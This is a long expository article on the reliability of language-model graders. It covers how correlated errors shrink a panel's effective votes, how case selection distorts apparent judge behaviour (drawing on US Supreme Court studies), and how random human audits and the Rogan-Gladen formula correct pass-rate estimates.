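In the second row, the panel has more effective votes than in the first, but it makes more mistakes, and more than any of its members alone. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, produced a similar pattern by altering some of the reference labels so that a subgroup of graders failed together. The effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while the majority vote became less reliable.

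### Nine graders, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured these correlations for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Three tests used short passages that 100 people had already labelled. In two (MNLI and SNLI), the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third (AlphaNLI), they chose the better of two explanations. The label that most people chose counted as correct. These three are classification tasks, so the study added RewardBench, in which a grader picks the better of two chatbot answers. Each test had 1,000 items.

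| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single grader | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

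The best single grader matched or beat the panel every time. This comparison favours the single grader a little, because the study used the same labels to find the best grader and to score it. That could account for a point or so, but not for its 6.5-point lead on SNLI. But a user without labels could not have known which grader to pick, because the best one changed from Qwen3 32B on MNLI to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI.

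All nine models agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, but on 29 of these (9.1%) they agreed on the wrong label. If their errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

Some of these errors may be defensible, since a label that 60 people chose and 40 rejected isn't clearly correct. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

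Using models from different developers didn't help much either. The three most correlated pairs on MNLI each combined models from different developers, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason before answering slightly reduced the panel's value, to 1.94 votes.

A panel with few effective votes can still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 grader configurations to check labels for online shopping, estimated that together they amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel beat each configuration on its own. Pooling is more likely to help when the members are about equally good. When one is much better than the rest, the others can outvote it.

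### Better graders share more of their errors

Hossain and colleagues compared small open-weight graders with recent large ones on the same 400 RewardBench pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Correlation between errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small graders | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
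| Six large and five small graders | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three large graders came from different companies, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. A panel mixing large and small graders had the highest effective number of independent votes, but the panel of three large graders was the most accurate on the first set of pairs. On a second set, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

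The cause of the higher correlation is unclear. Adjusting for how difficult the small graders found each pair barely changed the correlation. Wrong reference labels could contribute, because perfect graders would all appear to make the same error wherever a label was wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 items on which a decision model, a cheaper alternative to a language-model grader, had made confident errors. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. A related explanation is that the wording of the criteria pointed clearly to one answer and the human label gave another.

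Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. Ten graders marking 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but from only 100 pairs. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference between two sets of answers, but a test that counted each pair once did not.

### Replacing a grader or asking it again

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether upgrading a grader makes it more accurate. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a significant difference after a correction for multiple tests, and both were between the smallest Qwen3 and the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, that step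 raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No grader was best on every data set.

They also built juries by asking one grader the same question several times. This removes only noise, and there was little of it. On LLMBar, the correlation between repeated votes was at least 0.94 for the Qwen graders, so five votes were worth at most about 1.05 independent votes. The smallest Qwen's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This small rise is not the benefit that juries are supposed to bring, because a grader that is right less than half the time should get worse with more independent votes. Five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%.

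The MiniMax graders' repeated votes were less correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71, but at that level any number of them is still equivalent to at most about 1.5 independent votes. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

### A panel's worth in human labels

Effective votes measure a panel's worth in votes by language models. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked instead how many human labels would do the same job as the panel. They ran 32 models from ten developers on the same three kinds of passage as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and compared the panel's split of votes with the split among 100 people.

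Suppose people divide 60%, 30% and 10% between three labels. A single human label, drawn at random, puts 100% on one of them. Its expected squared distance from the human split is:

*1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54*

The average of *m* human labels has an expected squared distance of 0.54/*m*. If the panel splits 90%, 10% and 0%, its squared distance is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. The panel is therefore worth 0.54/0.14, or about 3.9 human labels.

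Li and colleagues averaged both distances over all the items before dividing. The 32 models were worth 2.3 human labels on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. An unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

This measures how well a panel reproduces human disagreement, which is not always the aim. If all 32 models chose the most popular label in the example, the majority verdict would be right, but the panel would be worth only 2.1 human labels. The same panels were worth 4.2 to 6.5 human labels when Li and colleagues measured how much the models varied in their departures from the human split, but had about two effective votes when measured by right and wrong answers. A claim that a panel replaces a certain number of people therefore means little unless the task is stated.

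### Aggregation that allows for shared causes

Giving more accurate graders more weight does little to correct the errors that graders share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, this weighting raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid-Skene method, which infers each grader's error rates from patterns of agreement, lowered it to 70.7%. That method assumes that graders err independently, so it can treat a shared error as the correct answer.

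Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, model the shared causes directly. With one such cause, the length of the answer, a simple version is:

*grader's score = a × quality + b × length + noise*

Each grader has its own *a* and *b*. Graders with a high *b* score long answers higher, whatever their quality, which leaves a pattern in the correlations between graders. CARE looks for such patterns and doesn't require length to be specified in advance as the cause. It first separates direct links between a few graders, such as two versions of one model, from factors that influence many of them. It then identifies which factor is quality and weights the graders' scores to estimate it.

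The main version of the method rests on three assumptions:

- Only a few pairs of graders have direct links.
- The shared factors are independent of one another and affect the graders in distinct patterns.
- Quality is the strongest shared factor. If this is doubtful, a small set of answers with human ratings can identify it instead.

The second assumption fails if longer answers tend to be better, or if every grader weights length and quality in the same ratio. Suppose *b* is half of *a* for every grader. Then each score is *a* × (quality + length/2) plus noise, and no analysis of the scores can separate quality from length. CARE therefore works best on biases that affect some graders much more than others. If the third assumption fails because length has more influence than quality, it will report length as quality.

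Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 data sets with 11 to 20 small graders. CARE had the lowest error on all six sets that used numerical scores. Its largest improvement was 26.8% over majority voting, on a set called UltraFeedback. A plain average of the scores achieved most of that improvement, and CARE's error was 9% lower than the average's. UltraFeedback is also poorly suited to detecting a bias that language models share because, as *RoPoLL* points out, its reference labels come from GPT-4.

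On five of the other six sets, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate, but it wasn't always the same version. On one set of human preferences, the first version was right 54% of the time, majority voting 63%, and the second version 70%. A user would need some human labels to know which version to trust.

Hossain and colleagues instead gave a majority less weight when its members usually made the same mistakes. This method did no better than plain majority voting on eight sets of factual claims.

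### How choosing members can build in a bias

The most accurate graders may not form the best panel, because they may duplicate one another. Since graders vote separately, a researcher can work out from one set of verdicts what any panel would have decided, which is impossible with a court whose members deliberate. Li and colleagues did this for all 3,365,856 possible panels of seven from their 32 models, and for all panels of five. On four data sets, there was always a panel both more accurate and more varied than the panel of the most accurate models. Swapping at most two members was enough to increase variety by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models removed ranked between first and sixth for accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

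The gains in accuracy may not hold on new items. Li and colleagues used the same 1,000 items to choose the panels and to measure their accuracy, and the best of several thousand candidates will usually look about a point better by luck.

A more serious problem arises when the standard for choosing graders is itself in dispute. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three qualified examiners and 26 graders mark the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The official rules don't say how to mark an answer that reaches the right conclusion but omits the decisive section of the law. Three answers did this, and the examiners split over them:

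| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 |

Suppose a team picks the grader whose marks come closest to the examiners' average. On these answers, a grader that agreed exactly with examiner A would be off by 3.7 points on average, and one that agreed with B by only 1.6. The team would reject the first because two of the three examiners happened to hold the other view. The team could even pick a grader that gave all three answers a 5, which no examiner thought they deserved.

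Choosing graders by their agreement with the examiners would strengthen an existing tendency to score the three disputed answers higher than examiner A did. Akarajaradwong and colleagues did not choose their 26 graders this way, yet 22 of them gave the three answers an average of 5 or more, and three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near examiner A, with an average of 2.3, and even it gave one of the answers 5.5. Three answers to one question are slim evidence about legal grading in general, but they show how agreement can mislead. Across all 15 answers, three leading graders agreed with one another far more than the examiners did (0.77 against 0.36, where 1 is perfect). Most of this apparent advantage in consistency came from not representing examiner A's view, since the figures were 0.79 and 0.73 without the three disputed answers.

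A team in this position could report each grader's agreement with each examiner separately. It could also ask the exam authority to settle the rule, then write the decision into the grading instructions.

### What a change of members can reveal

Changing a panel's members shows whether a ranking depends on who does the grading. In Zhu and colleagues' MT-Bench data, five graders, each working alone, put three different candidates first between them. The Qwen grader had its own model tied for first, although the full panel ranked that model last. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that replacing a Claude Sonnet grader with Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed the order of 18% to 29% of pairs of candidates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot questions. Agreement was much closer on AlpacaEval, another chatbot test.

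A common check is to remove one grader at a time and see whether the ranking changes. *SHARP* (2026), which ranks 11 models by the social harm in their answers, did this with a panel of three. Removing one grader left the order unchanged, and removing either of the others changed it slightly. *AlienBench* (2026) set its standard in advance, calling a ranking stable if it correlates with the full panel's ranking at 0.9 or higher. It also checks whether a candidate falls in the ranking when the grader from the same developer is removed, which would suggest family favouritism.

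These checks are easier to pass than they seem, because the full panel and the reduced one share most of their graders. If *k* graders gave unrelated scores, the full panel's averages would still correlate with those of the panel without one member at √((*k* − 1)/*k*). That is 0.82 for three graders and 0.94 for nine, so a panel of nine could meet a threshold of 0.9 even if its scores were pure noise. Comparing two halves of the panel that share no graders is a harder test.

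Changing which graders are on a panel cannot reveal an error that all of them share. Suppose candidate X deserves 70 points and candidate Y deserves 75, but every grader gives X 10 extra points for writing longer answers. X then wins by 5 points, whichever graders are added or removed. The ranking is stable but wrong, and only comparison with an outside standard could show the error.

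## How the choice of cases distorts what judges and graders appear to do

During the twentieth century, the US Courts of Appeals reversed the lower court in about 30% of their published decisions, while the Supreme Court reversed in about 60%. In *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, Kastellec and Lax (2008) attribute this gap to the cases each court hears. The appeals courts hear many routine appeals, while the Supreme Court chooses nearly all its cases and often picks those it wants to reverse. This explanation is more likely than Supreme Court justices being twice as ready to overrule other judges.

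This is an example of **case selection**, any process that makes the observed cases unrepresentative of the cases we want to draw conclusions about. Graders' records are selected in similar ways. A benchmark designer picks the prompts, a system sends only some answers to a second grader, and an engineer saves only some verdicts. If every grader marks every answer, we can compare the graders with one another, but the answers may still be unrepresentative.

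### Which disputes reach trial

Case selection begins long before a case reaches the Supreme Court. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein asked which disputes go to trial and which settle. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain their model. The facts of a case are a point on a line, and the legal standard is another point. The plaintiff wins if the facts lie to the right of the standard. Both sides know the standard, but each reads the facts with some random error and works out its own estimate of the probability that the plaintiff will win. They go to trial if:

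*plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > extra cost of a trial / amount at stake*

The extra cost is how much more the two sides together would spend on a trial than on settling. If their estimates differ by less than this ratio, some settlement would leave both sides better off, and the model assumes they find it.

Suppose the two sides are fighting over $100,000 and a trial would cost them $20,000 more in total than settling. They go to trial if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points. The plaintiff thinks the facts lie exactly on the standard and estimates a 50% chance. The defendant's reading is one standard error further left, which gives the plaintiff a 16% chance. The gap is 34 points, so there is a trial. If we move both readings two standard errors to the left, the estimates fall to about 2% and 0.1%, a gap of only 2 points,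 and the case settles. The two sides disagree about the facts just as much, but the disagreement hardly affects who they expect to win. Close cases are therefore more likely to reach trial.

Priest and Klein's best-known prediction is that the plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50%, however strict the law is, as both sides read the facts more accurately. Only cases very near the legal standard then go to trial, and about half of those lie on each side of it. The prediction requires that both sides have equal stakes and that almost all cases settle. Klerman and Lee put the US settlement rate at about two-thirds, and report that nearly all studies find win rates other than 50%. But Joel Waldfogel found win rates very close to 50% where trials were rare, and Chang, using about half a million observations from Taiwan, reports "strongly suggestive" evidence for the model.

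The broader claim that trials are not a random sample of disputes has held up much better. But the direction of the selection varies, so knowing that selection took place is not enough to correct for it. In a study of medical malpractice, experts reviewed both settled and litigated claims. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time and other claims 23%, so weak claims were overrepresented at trial. Klerman found the opposite in thirteenth-century private prosecutions, using a period when judges took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the litigated cases and 37% in the settled ones.

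### An artificial Supreme Court

Nobody knows how the Supreme Court would have decided the cases it turned down, so researchers can't check conclusions from its chosen cases against the truth. Kastellec and Lax got around this by simulating a court whose preferences they knew:

1. They took a random sample of published appeals court decisions from 1960 to 1990 about police searches, and copied it ten times to make a universe of 12,610 cases.
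2. They assigned a weight to each fact that might affect whether the Court would uphold a search, such as whether the police had a warrant.
3. They used the weights to calculate the probability of upholding each search, then let chance decide the outcome with that probability. The simulated court upheld about 75% of searches, which is the conservative outcome.
4. They selected 300 cases, about 120 of them by a particular rule and the other 180 at random.
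5. They estimated the weights from those 300 cases alone, as a researcher would from the Court's real decisions, and compared the estimates with the true weights.

They repeated the last two steps 1,000 times for each rule. The weights are in logits. A search starts at 1.97, and searching a home subtracts 2.77, which leaves −0.80, or a 31% chance that the Court upholds the search. A warrant adds 1.73, which raises the chance to 72%.

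The "close" rule selected cases in which the probability of upholding the search was between 45% and 55%. The "anomalous" rule selected cases whose outcome was unlikely given the facts, meaning that the court upheld a search that had a 36% or lower probability of being upheld, or struck down one that had a probability of 87% or higher. Both rules also had one-sided versions, such as selecting only the anomalous cases in which the court struck down the search (the liberal outcome). For comparison, Kastellec and Lax also selected all 300 cases at random.

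| How the court chose its cases | Liberal share of its decisions (true share about 25%) | Wrong predictions for cases it did not take |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25% | 19% |
| Close | 36% | 18% |
| Anomalous | about 35% | 30% |
| Anomalous, liberal only | 55% | 53% |

About a quarter of the 180 random cases, or 45, are liberal. If the court adds 120 close cases, about half of them liberal, the liberal share is 105 out of 300, or 35%. If it adds 120 liberal cases, the share is 165 out of 300, or 55%. The court's preferences are the same in every row, but an observer who counted votes would think some of these courts were much more liberal than others.

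The close rule barely affects the predictions, because it depends only on the facts. Among cases with the same facts, the court upholds the same share of searches in the sample as in the full universe. The estimated weights may be imprecise, but they are not systematically wrong. The anomalous rule also depends on the outcome, so it selects home searches that the court unexpectedly upheld and other searches that it unexpectedly struck down. This hides the effect of searching a home. In the full universe, searching a home lowers the chance that the court upholds the search by about 40 percentage points, but the typical estimate under the anomalous rule was a rise of 3.5 points.

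Small samples caused some of the errors too. A researcher with 300 random cases would often have missed four of the nine influences that Kastellec and Lax checked. Selection made this much worse. For example, a researcher would almost never have detected the influence of the extent of the search under any of the anomalous rules, although its true weight was substantial.

Selection also made wrong estimates look reliable. A 95% interval should exclude the true weight about 5% of the time, but for searches that police made while arresting someone, it did so in every run under two of the anomalous rules. The standard errors would not have revealed the problem. For warrants, they were smallest under the two rules that produced the least accurate estimates.

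### Disobedience that never happened

The wrong predictions matter for research on whether lower courts obey the Supreme Court. David Klein and Robert Hume had estimated weights from the Supreme Court's decisions and used them to predict how it would decide each appeals court case. They counted the appeals court as disobedient when it decided the other way, which happened in 21% of cases.

In the simulation, the lower courts always reach the outcome the Supreme Court would want, so any apparent disobedience is the researcher's mistake. This method would still label 19% of decisions disobedient when the Court chooses cases at random, because facts predict outcomes imperfectly. Under the worst rule for choosing cases in the table, it would label 53% disobedient, whereas guessing that the Court would uphold every search would be wrong only 25% of the time.

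Kastellec and Lax also found that in 42% of the supposedly disobedient decisions in Klein and Hume's real data, the judges had gone against their own political leanings as well as the Supreme Court's. Liberal panels, for example, had upheld searches that the Court would supposedly have struck down. Judges have little reason to defy a higher court to reach a result they dislike, so many of these decisions were probably mislabeled as disobedient.

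The simulation can't show how large the errors are in real research. Kastellec and Lax invented the selection rules, and nobody knows what share of its cases the Court chooses by each rule. They took most of the "true" weights from the Court's docket, which selection had already affected. Their anomalies are also purely random, whereas a surprising decision by a real court may reflect a fact the researcher failed to record. But they chose 60% of each sample at random, which makes the distortion smaller than it would be if the Court chose every case by one rule.

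### Do the justices choose cases that divide them?

More recently, Beim and Rader's *Setting the Supreme Court's Policy Agenda* compared legal questions of similar importance and found that the Court was more likely to review those that divided judges ideologically. The justices then split along the same lines when they decided those questions.

*The Active Vices* (Johnson, 2023) compared the cases the Court chooses to hear with its "shadow docket", the emergency requests that parties bring to it. Johnson estimated the justices' ideal points for the 2018 and 2019 terms separately from 75 divided decisions in chosen cases and from 56 signed statements on emergency requests. The gap between Chief Justice Roberts, the most moderate conservative, and the liberal Elena Kagan was 50% larger in the chosen cases, and the gap between Roberts and Stephen Breyer, another liberal, was 92% larger.

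These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Votes don't fix the spread of an ideal-point scale, so the two gaps may be in different units. The correlation of 0.95 that Johnson reports between the two sets of positions doesn't rule this out, because stretching one of the scales wouldn't change it. The votes on emergency requests are also partly guesswork, because the Court rarely publishes them. Johnson counted every justice who signed a statement as voting for it and everyone else as voting against it. If one liberal justice signed a dissent and another silently agreed, they would appear to be on opposite sides, which could make the two blocs look less distinct than they were.

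The same issue led to a public dispute in 2023. Leib and Donnelly (2023), in *Statutory Interpretation in the 2020s*, studied 87 Supreme Court cases from three terms, all about the meaning of statutes, and concluded that the justices agree more than people think. In an op-ed about the study, they wrote that only 10 of the 87 cases had split the justices along the ideological lines that people might expect. Vladeck (2023), in *Selection Bias in Supreme Court Analyses*, accepted their analysis of the 87 cases but objected to drawing broader conclusions about the Court from them, because the justices had chosen which cases to decide.

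Vladeck's objection is sound, but the bias could go in either direction. If the Court prefers divisive questions, as Beim and Rader found, the justices would agree even more often on a random sample of appeals, which would strengthen Leib and Donnelly's conclusion. But Leib and Donnelly studied only statutory cases, which leaves out many constitutional disputes, where the Court may divide more often. Choosing divisive questions could also itself be a political act, and counting votes would not reveal it.

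Changes in the mix of cases can also distort trends over time. *Ruling for the Rich* (Prat, Scott Morton and Spitz, 2026) estimates how often Supreme Court justices vote for the outcome that favours the richer side. Appointees of the two parties looked similar in the 1950s but differed by 47 percentage points by 2022. During that period, Congress gave the Court almost complete control over which cases it hears. Part of the growth in the gap could therefore come from a change in the cases rather than in the justices' views.

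### Prompts that separate candidates

Benchmark designers often look for prompts on which candidates perform differently, because a prompt that every candidate answers equally well can't help to rank them. Suppose candidates A and B are equally good on 800 of 1,000 prompts, A is better on 120, and B is better on 80. Over all the prompts, A wins 12% of the time and B wins 8%, a gap of 4 points. If the designer keeps only the 200 prompts on which they differ, A wins 60% and B wins 40%, a gap of 20 points. A is still ahead, but someone choosing a model for everyday use would greatly overestimate the difference.

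The choice of prompts can also build a grader's preferences into a benchmark. If a designer uses a grader to find prompts that separate the candidates, the benchmark will contain a large share of prompts on which that grader scores the candidates' answers very differently, whether because of quality or something else. Another grader may give the same answers similar scores, and would therefore look less discerning on that benchmark.

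Arena-Hard Auto's developers report that the benchmark, whose 500 prompts come from real chatbot users, separates candidates well. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested the benchmark with four graders, which scored answers on five criteria, such as correctness and style, and also gave an overall verdict. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the overall verdicts the five scores could explain. The scores left about 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Yet when the researchers converted the verdicts into a ranking by the benchmark's usual method, the ranking looked almost perfectly stable. Some of the unexplained variation may be noise or a legitimate overall impression, but clear separation between candidates doesn't show that the graders followed the criteria.

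### Answers that reach a second grader

Many systems save money by using a cheap grader first and escalating an answer to a better grader only when the first is unsure. Suppose the two graders would agree on all of 900 clear answers and disagree on 30 of 100 close ones, or 3% overall. If the system escalates only the close answers, the second grader overturns 30% of the verdicts it reviews, much as the Supreme Court reverses more often than the appeals courts do. If the team also escalates 200 of the clear answers out of caution, the overturn rate falls to 10%, although neither grader has changed.

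Escalation can also make the better grader look worse. In the invented example below, the expensive grader is more accurate on both clear and close answers. But the log includes the cheap grader's final verdicts only on clear answers and the expensive grader's only on close ones.

| Grader | Accuracy on clear answers | Accuracy on close answers | Accuracy in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 98% | 65% | 98% |
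| Expensive | 99% | 75% | 75% |

An escalation log also leaves out the cheap grader's confident mistakes. If the cheap grader marks a wrong answer as right with high confidence, the answer never goes to the second grader. A team that studied only the escalated answers might conclude that the cheap grader errs mainly when its confidence is low, even though nobody had checked the answers it graded with high confidence.

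Keeping only the disputed answers is even riskier, because the selection then depends on the verdicts, as in Kastellec and Lax's anomalous rule. Suppose two graders both favor length, each passing 80% of long answers and 60% of equally good short ones, and their verdicts are otherwise independent. The first grader passes and the second fails 16% of the long answers (80% × 20%), and the reverse happens for another 16%. For short answers, both figures are 24% (60% × 40%). In a log of disputes, each grader therefore passes half of the long answers and half of the short ones, so the 20-point preference for length doesn't appear in the data.

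This happens because, among disputed answers, the odds that the first grader was the one to pass the answer are:

*(first grader's odds of passing it) / (second grader's odds of passing it)*

Anything that multiplies both graders' odds by the same amount cancels out. We can use a log of disputes to learn how two graders' preferences differ, but not which preferences they share. The log also leaves out every answer that both graders got wrong in the same way.

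### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

If the choice of answers affects some graders more than others, the graders' ranking should change from one benchmark to another. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders from nine companies on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 verdicts. MT-Bench compares the graders' verdicts with experts' preferences between chatbot answers. JudgeBench has 350 harder items, including maths and programming, each with a label showing which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of answers.

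Norman and colleagues ranked the graders by their agreement with the labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows the ranks of five graders, with their agreement in brackets.

| Grader | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 (0.51) | 2 (0.84) | 1 (0.90) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 (0.49) | 1 (0.88) | 4 (0.88) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 (0.47) | 20 (0.28) | 17 (0.77) |
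| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 (0.44) | 8 (0.63) | 2 (0.89) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 (0.43) | 5 (0.72) | 10 (0.83) |

Eleven of the 21 graders moved at least four places between benchmarks. The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but the full list of ranks shows that Llama 3.3 70B fell 15, from fifth to 20th.

Some of this movement is probably due to chance. The 21 graders span 13.5 points (hundredths of the agreement scale) on MT-Bench and 60 on JudgeBench. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons, so a rough calculation gives each grader a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The 12 graders ranked sixth to 17th there span only about 3 points, so their order means little. MiniMax M2.7's rise of 12 places from MT-Bench to JudgeBench therefore exaggerates the change.

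Chance can't explain all of it, however. The rankings on JudgeBench and RewardBench correlate at 0.89, while the MT-Bench ranking correlates with each at only about 0.5. Llama did badly on both JudgeBench and RewardBench, and its agreement on JudgeBench was less than half that of most graders. Norman and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks measure different things. A grader can be good at matching experts' preferences but poor at recognising a correct solution, or the reverse.

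The remaining change in rank comes from case mix and skill acting together, so it can't be divided between them. Every grader marked the same items within each benchmark. If harder items lowered every grader's agreement by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. The ranking changes only if graders have different strengths, and the case mix then determines how much each strength counts.

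Suppose grader X is right on 90% of style questions and 60% of maths questions, while grader Y is right on 85% and 80%. If a benchmark is 90% style and 10% maths, X wins by 87% to 84.5%. If the split is even, Y wins by 82.5% to 75%, though neither grader's skills have changed. X wins only when style questions make up more than 80% of the benchmark, so a team choosing between the graders needs to know what share of its own work is maths.

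The results for answer order show that harder items affect graders unequally. Norman and colleagues measured how often a verdict changed when they swapped the two answers. For Llama, the rate rose from 8% on MT-Bench to 25% on the harder JudgeBench, while for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 4% to 2%. Measuring order bias only on easy items would have missed most of the difference between the two graders.

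These rankings apply to graders with little or no reasoning, because Norman and colleagues switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in most models that have it, to keep conditions similar across graders. Reasoning might help more with the maths and programming in JudgeBench than with the preferences in MT-Bench, so the ranking could change again in normal use.

The treatment of ties in the study is another form of case selection. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, but its agreement after correction for chance was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to the correction. The formula for it is:

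*corrected agreement = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

The grader agreed with the experts on 85% of comparisons, but its agreement corrected for chance was 0.51. The paper puts chance agreement at about one third, which would lower 85% only to 0.77. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties. The 85% leaves out every comparison that the experts called a tie, and the corrected figure appears to include them. If it does, 0.51 implies agreement on about 67% of all comparisons, and leaving out the closest calls would have raised the grader's apparent agreement by about 18 percentage points.

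A researcher could separate case mix from skill by comparing graders on one kind of item at a time, such as maths, in each benchmark. If the graders' ranking stayed the same within each kind and only the overall ranking changed, the benchmarks' different mixes of items would explain the change. If the ranking also changed among the maths items, the benchmarks would have to differ in some other way, such as the difficulty of the items or the standard used to label them.

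## Correcting the estimates with human audits

Comparing graders with one another can reveal their individual errors but not a bias they all share. Three pass/fail graders supply seven figures: three pass rates, three measures of how closely each pair's verdicts go together, and one such measure for all three graders. There are also seven unknowns, which are the true pass rate and each grader's two error rates. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) shows how to solve for all seven without human labels. The method requires every grader to do better than chance and the graders' errors to be independent of one another, given whether the answer is right.

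When graders share errors, this method gives wrong estimates with no sign of a problem. Suppose 50% of answers are right, another 10% are wrong but long, and every grader marks those long answers as right. The method then estimates that 60% of the answers are right, and its model fits perfectly. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of such estimates rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the graders' errors became more dependent. Estimates that used human labels on a random 10% of items had an average error below 1 point at every level of dependence. A team can't tell from the verdicts alone how dependent the errors are, so without human labels it doesn't know how far off its estimate is.

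An outside standard, usually human labels, is therefore necessary. People can't label everything, so the practical tool is a **random audit**, which compares the grader's verdicts with human labels on items drawn with known probabilities.

### Correcting a pass rate

Two numbers describe the errors of a pass/fail grader. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Its pass rate on a set of answers is:

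*observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)*

Solving for the true rate gives:

*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to graders. If sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.8 and the grader passes 55% of answers, the true pass rate is 0.35/0.7, or 50%.

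The team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that humans have labelled. The formula still works if the next test set has a different share of right answers. It fails if the right answers in that set are harder to recognise, or the wrong ones harder to catch, than those in the labelled set.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. When J is 0.7, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes 1.4 points, and when J is 0.1, it becomes ten points.

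### One calibration for two candidates

Measuring a grader's error rates once and reusing them for every candidate saves on expensive labels, but it can make comparisons between candidates less accurate. Suppose the grader above has a specificity of only 0.7 on a second candidate, whose wrong answers are more persuasive. This candidate is also right 50% of the time, but the grader passes 60% of its answers. With the first candidate's error rates, the formula gives a corrected estimate of 0.40/0.7, or 57%. The two candidates are equally good, but the correction widens the second's lead from 5 points to 7.

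*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found much larger errors with real graders. Two graders read the reasoning that two candidates, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave for multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The questions have known answers, so Fiedler could compare each estimate with the truth. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen on the biology questions, in percentage points. The reused calibration comes from Qwen's answers alone, as it might when a team compares a new model with one whose answers it has already labelled.

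| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Formula, Qwen's calibration for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Formula, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 |

With the reused calibration, both estimates had 95% intervals entirely below zero, so they looked conclusive. Separate calibrations removed this false certainty, but the intervals were about 100 points wide because J was only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers.

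Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Some of this gap may come from the task, because the grader had to judge whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but its verdicts were scored on whether the final letter was right. Failing an answer with the right letter but thin reasoning would therefore count as an error.

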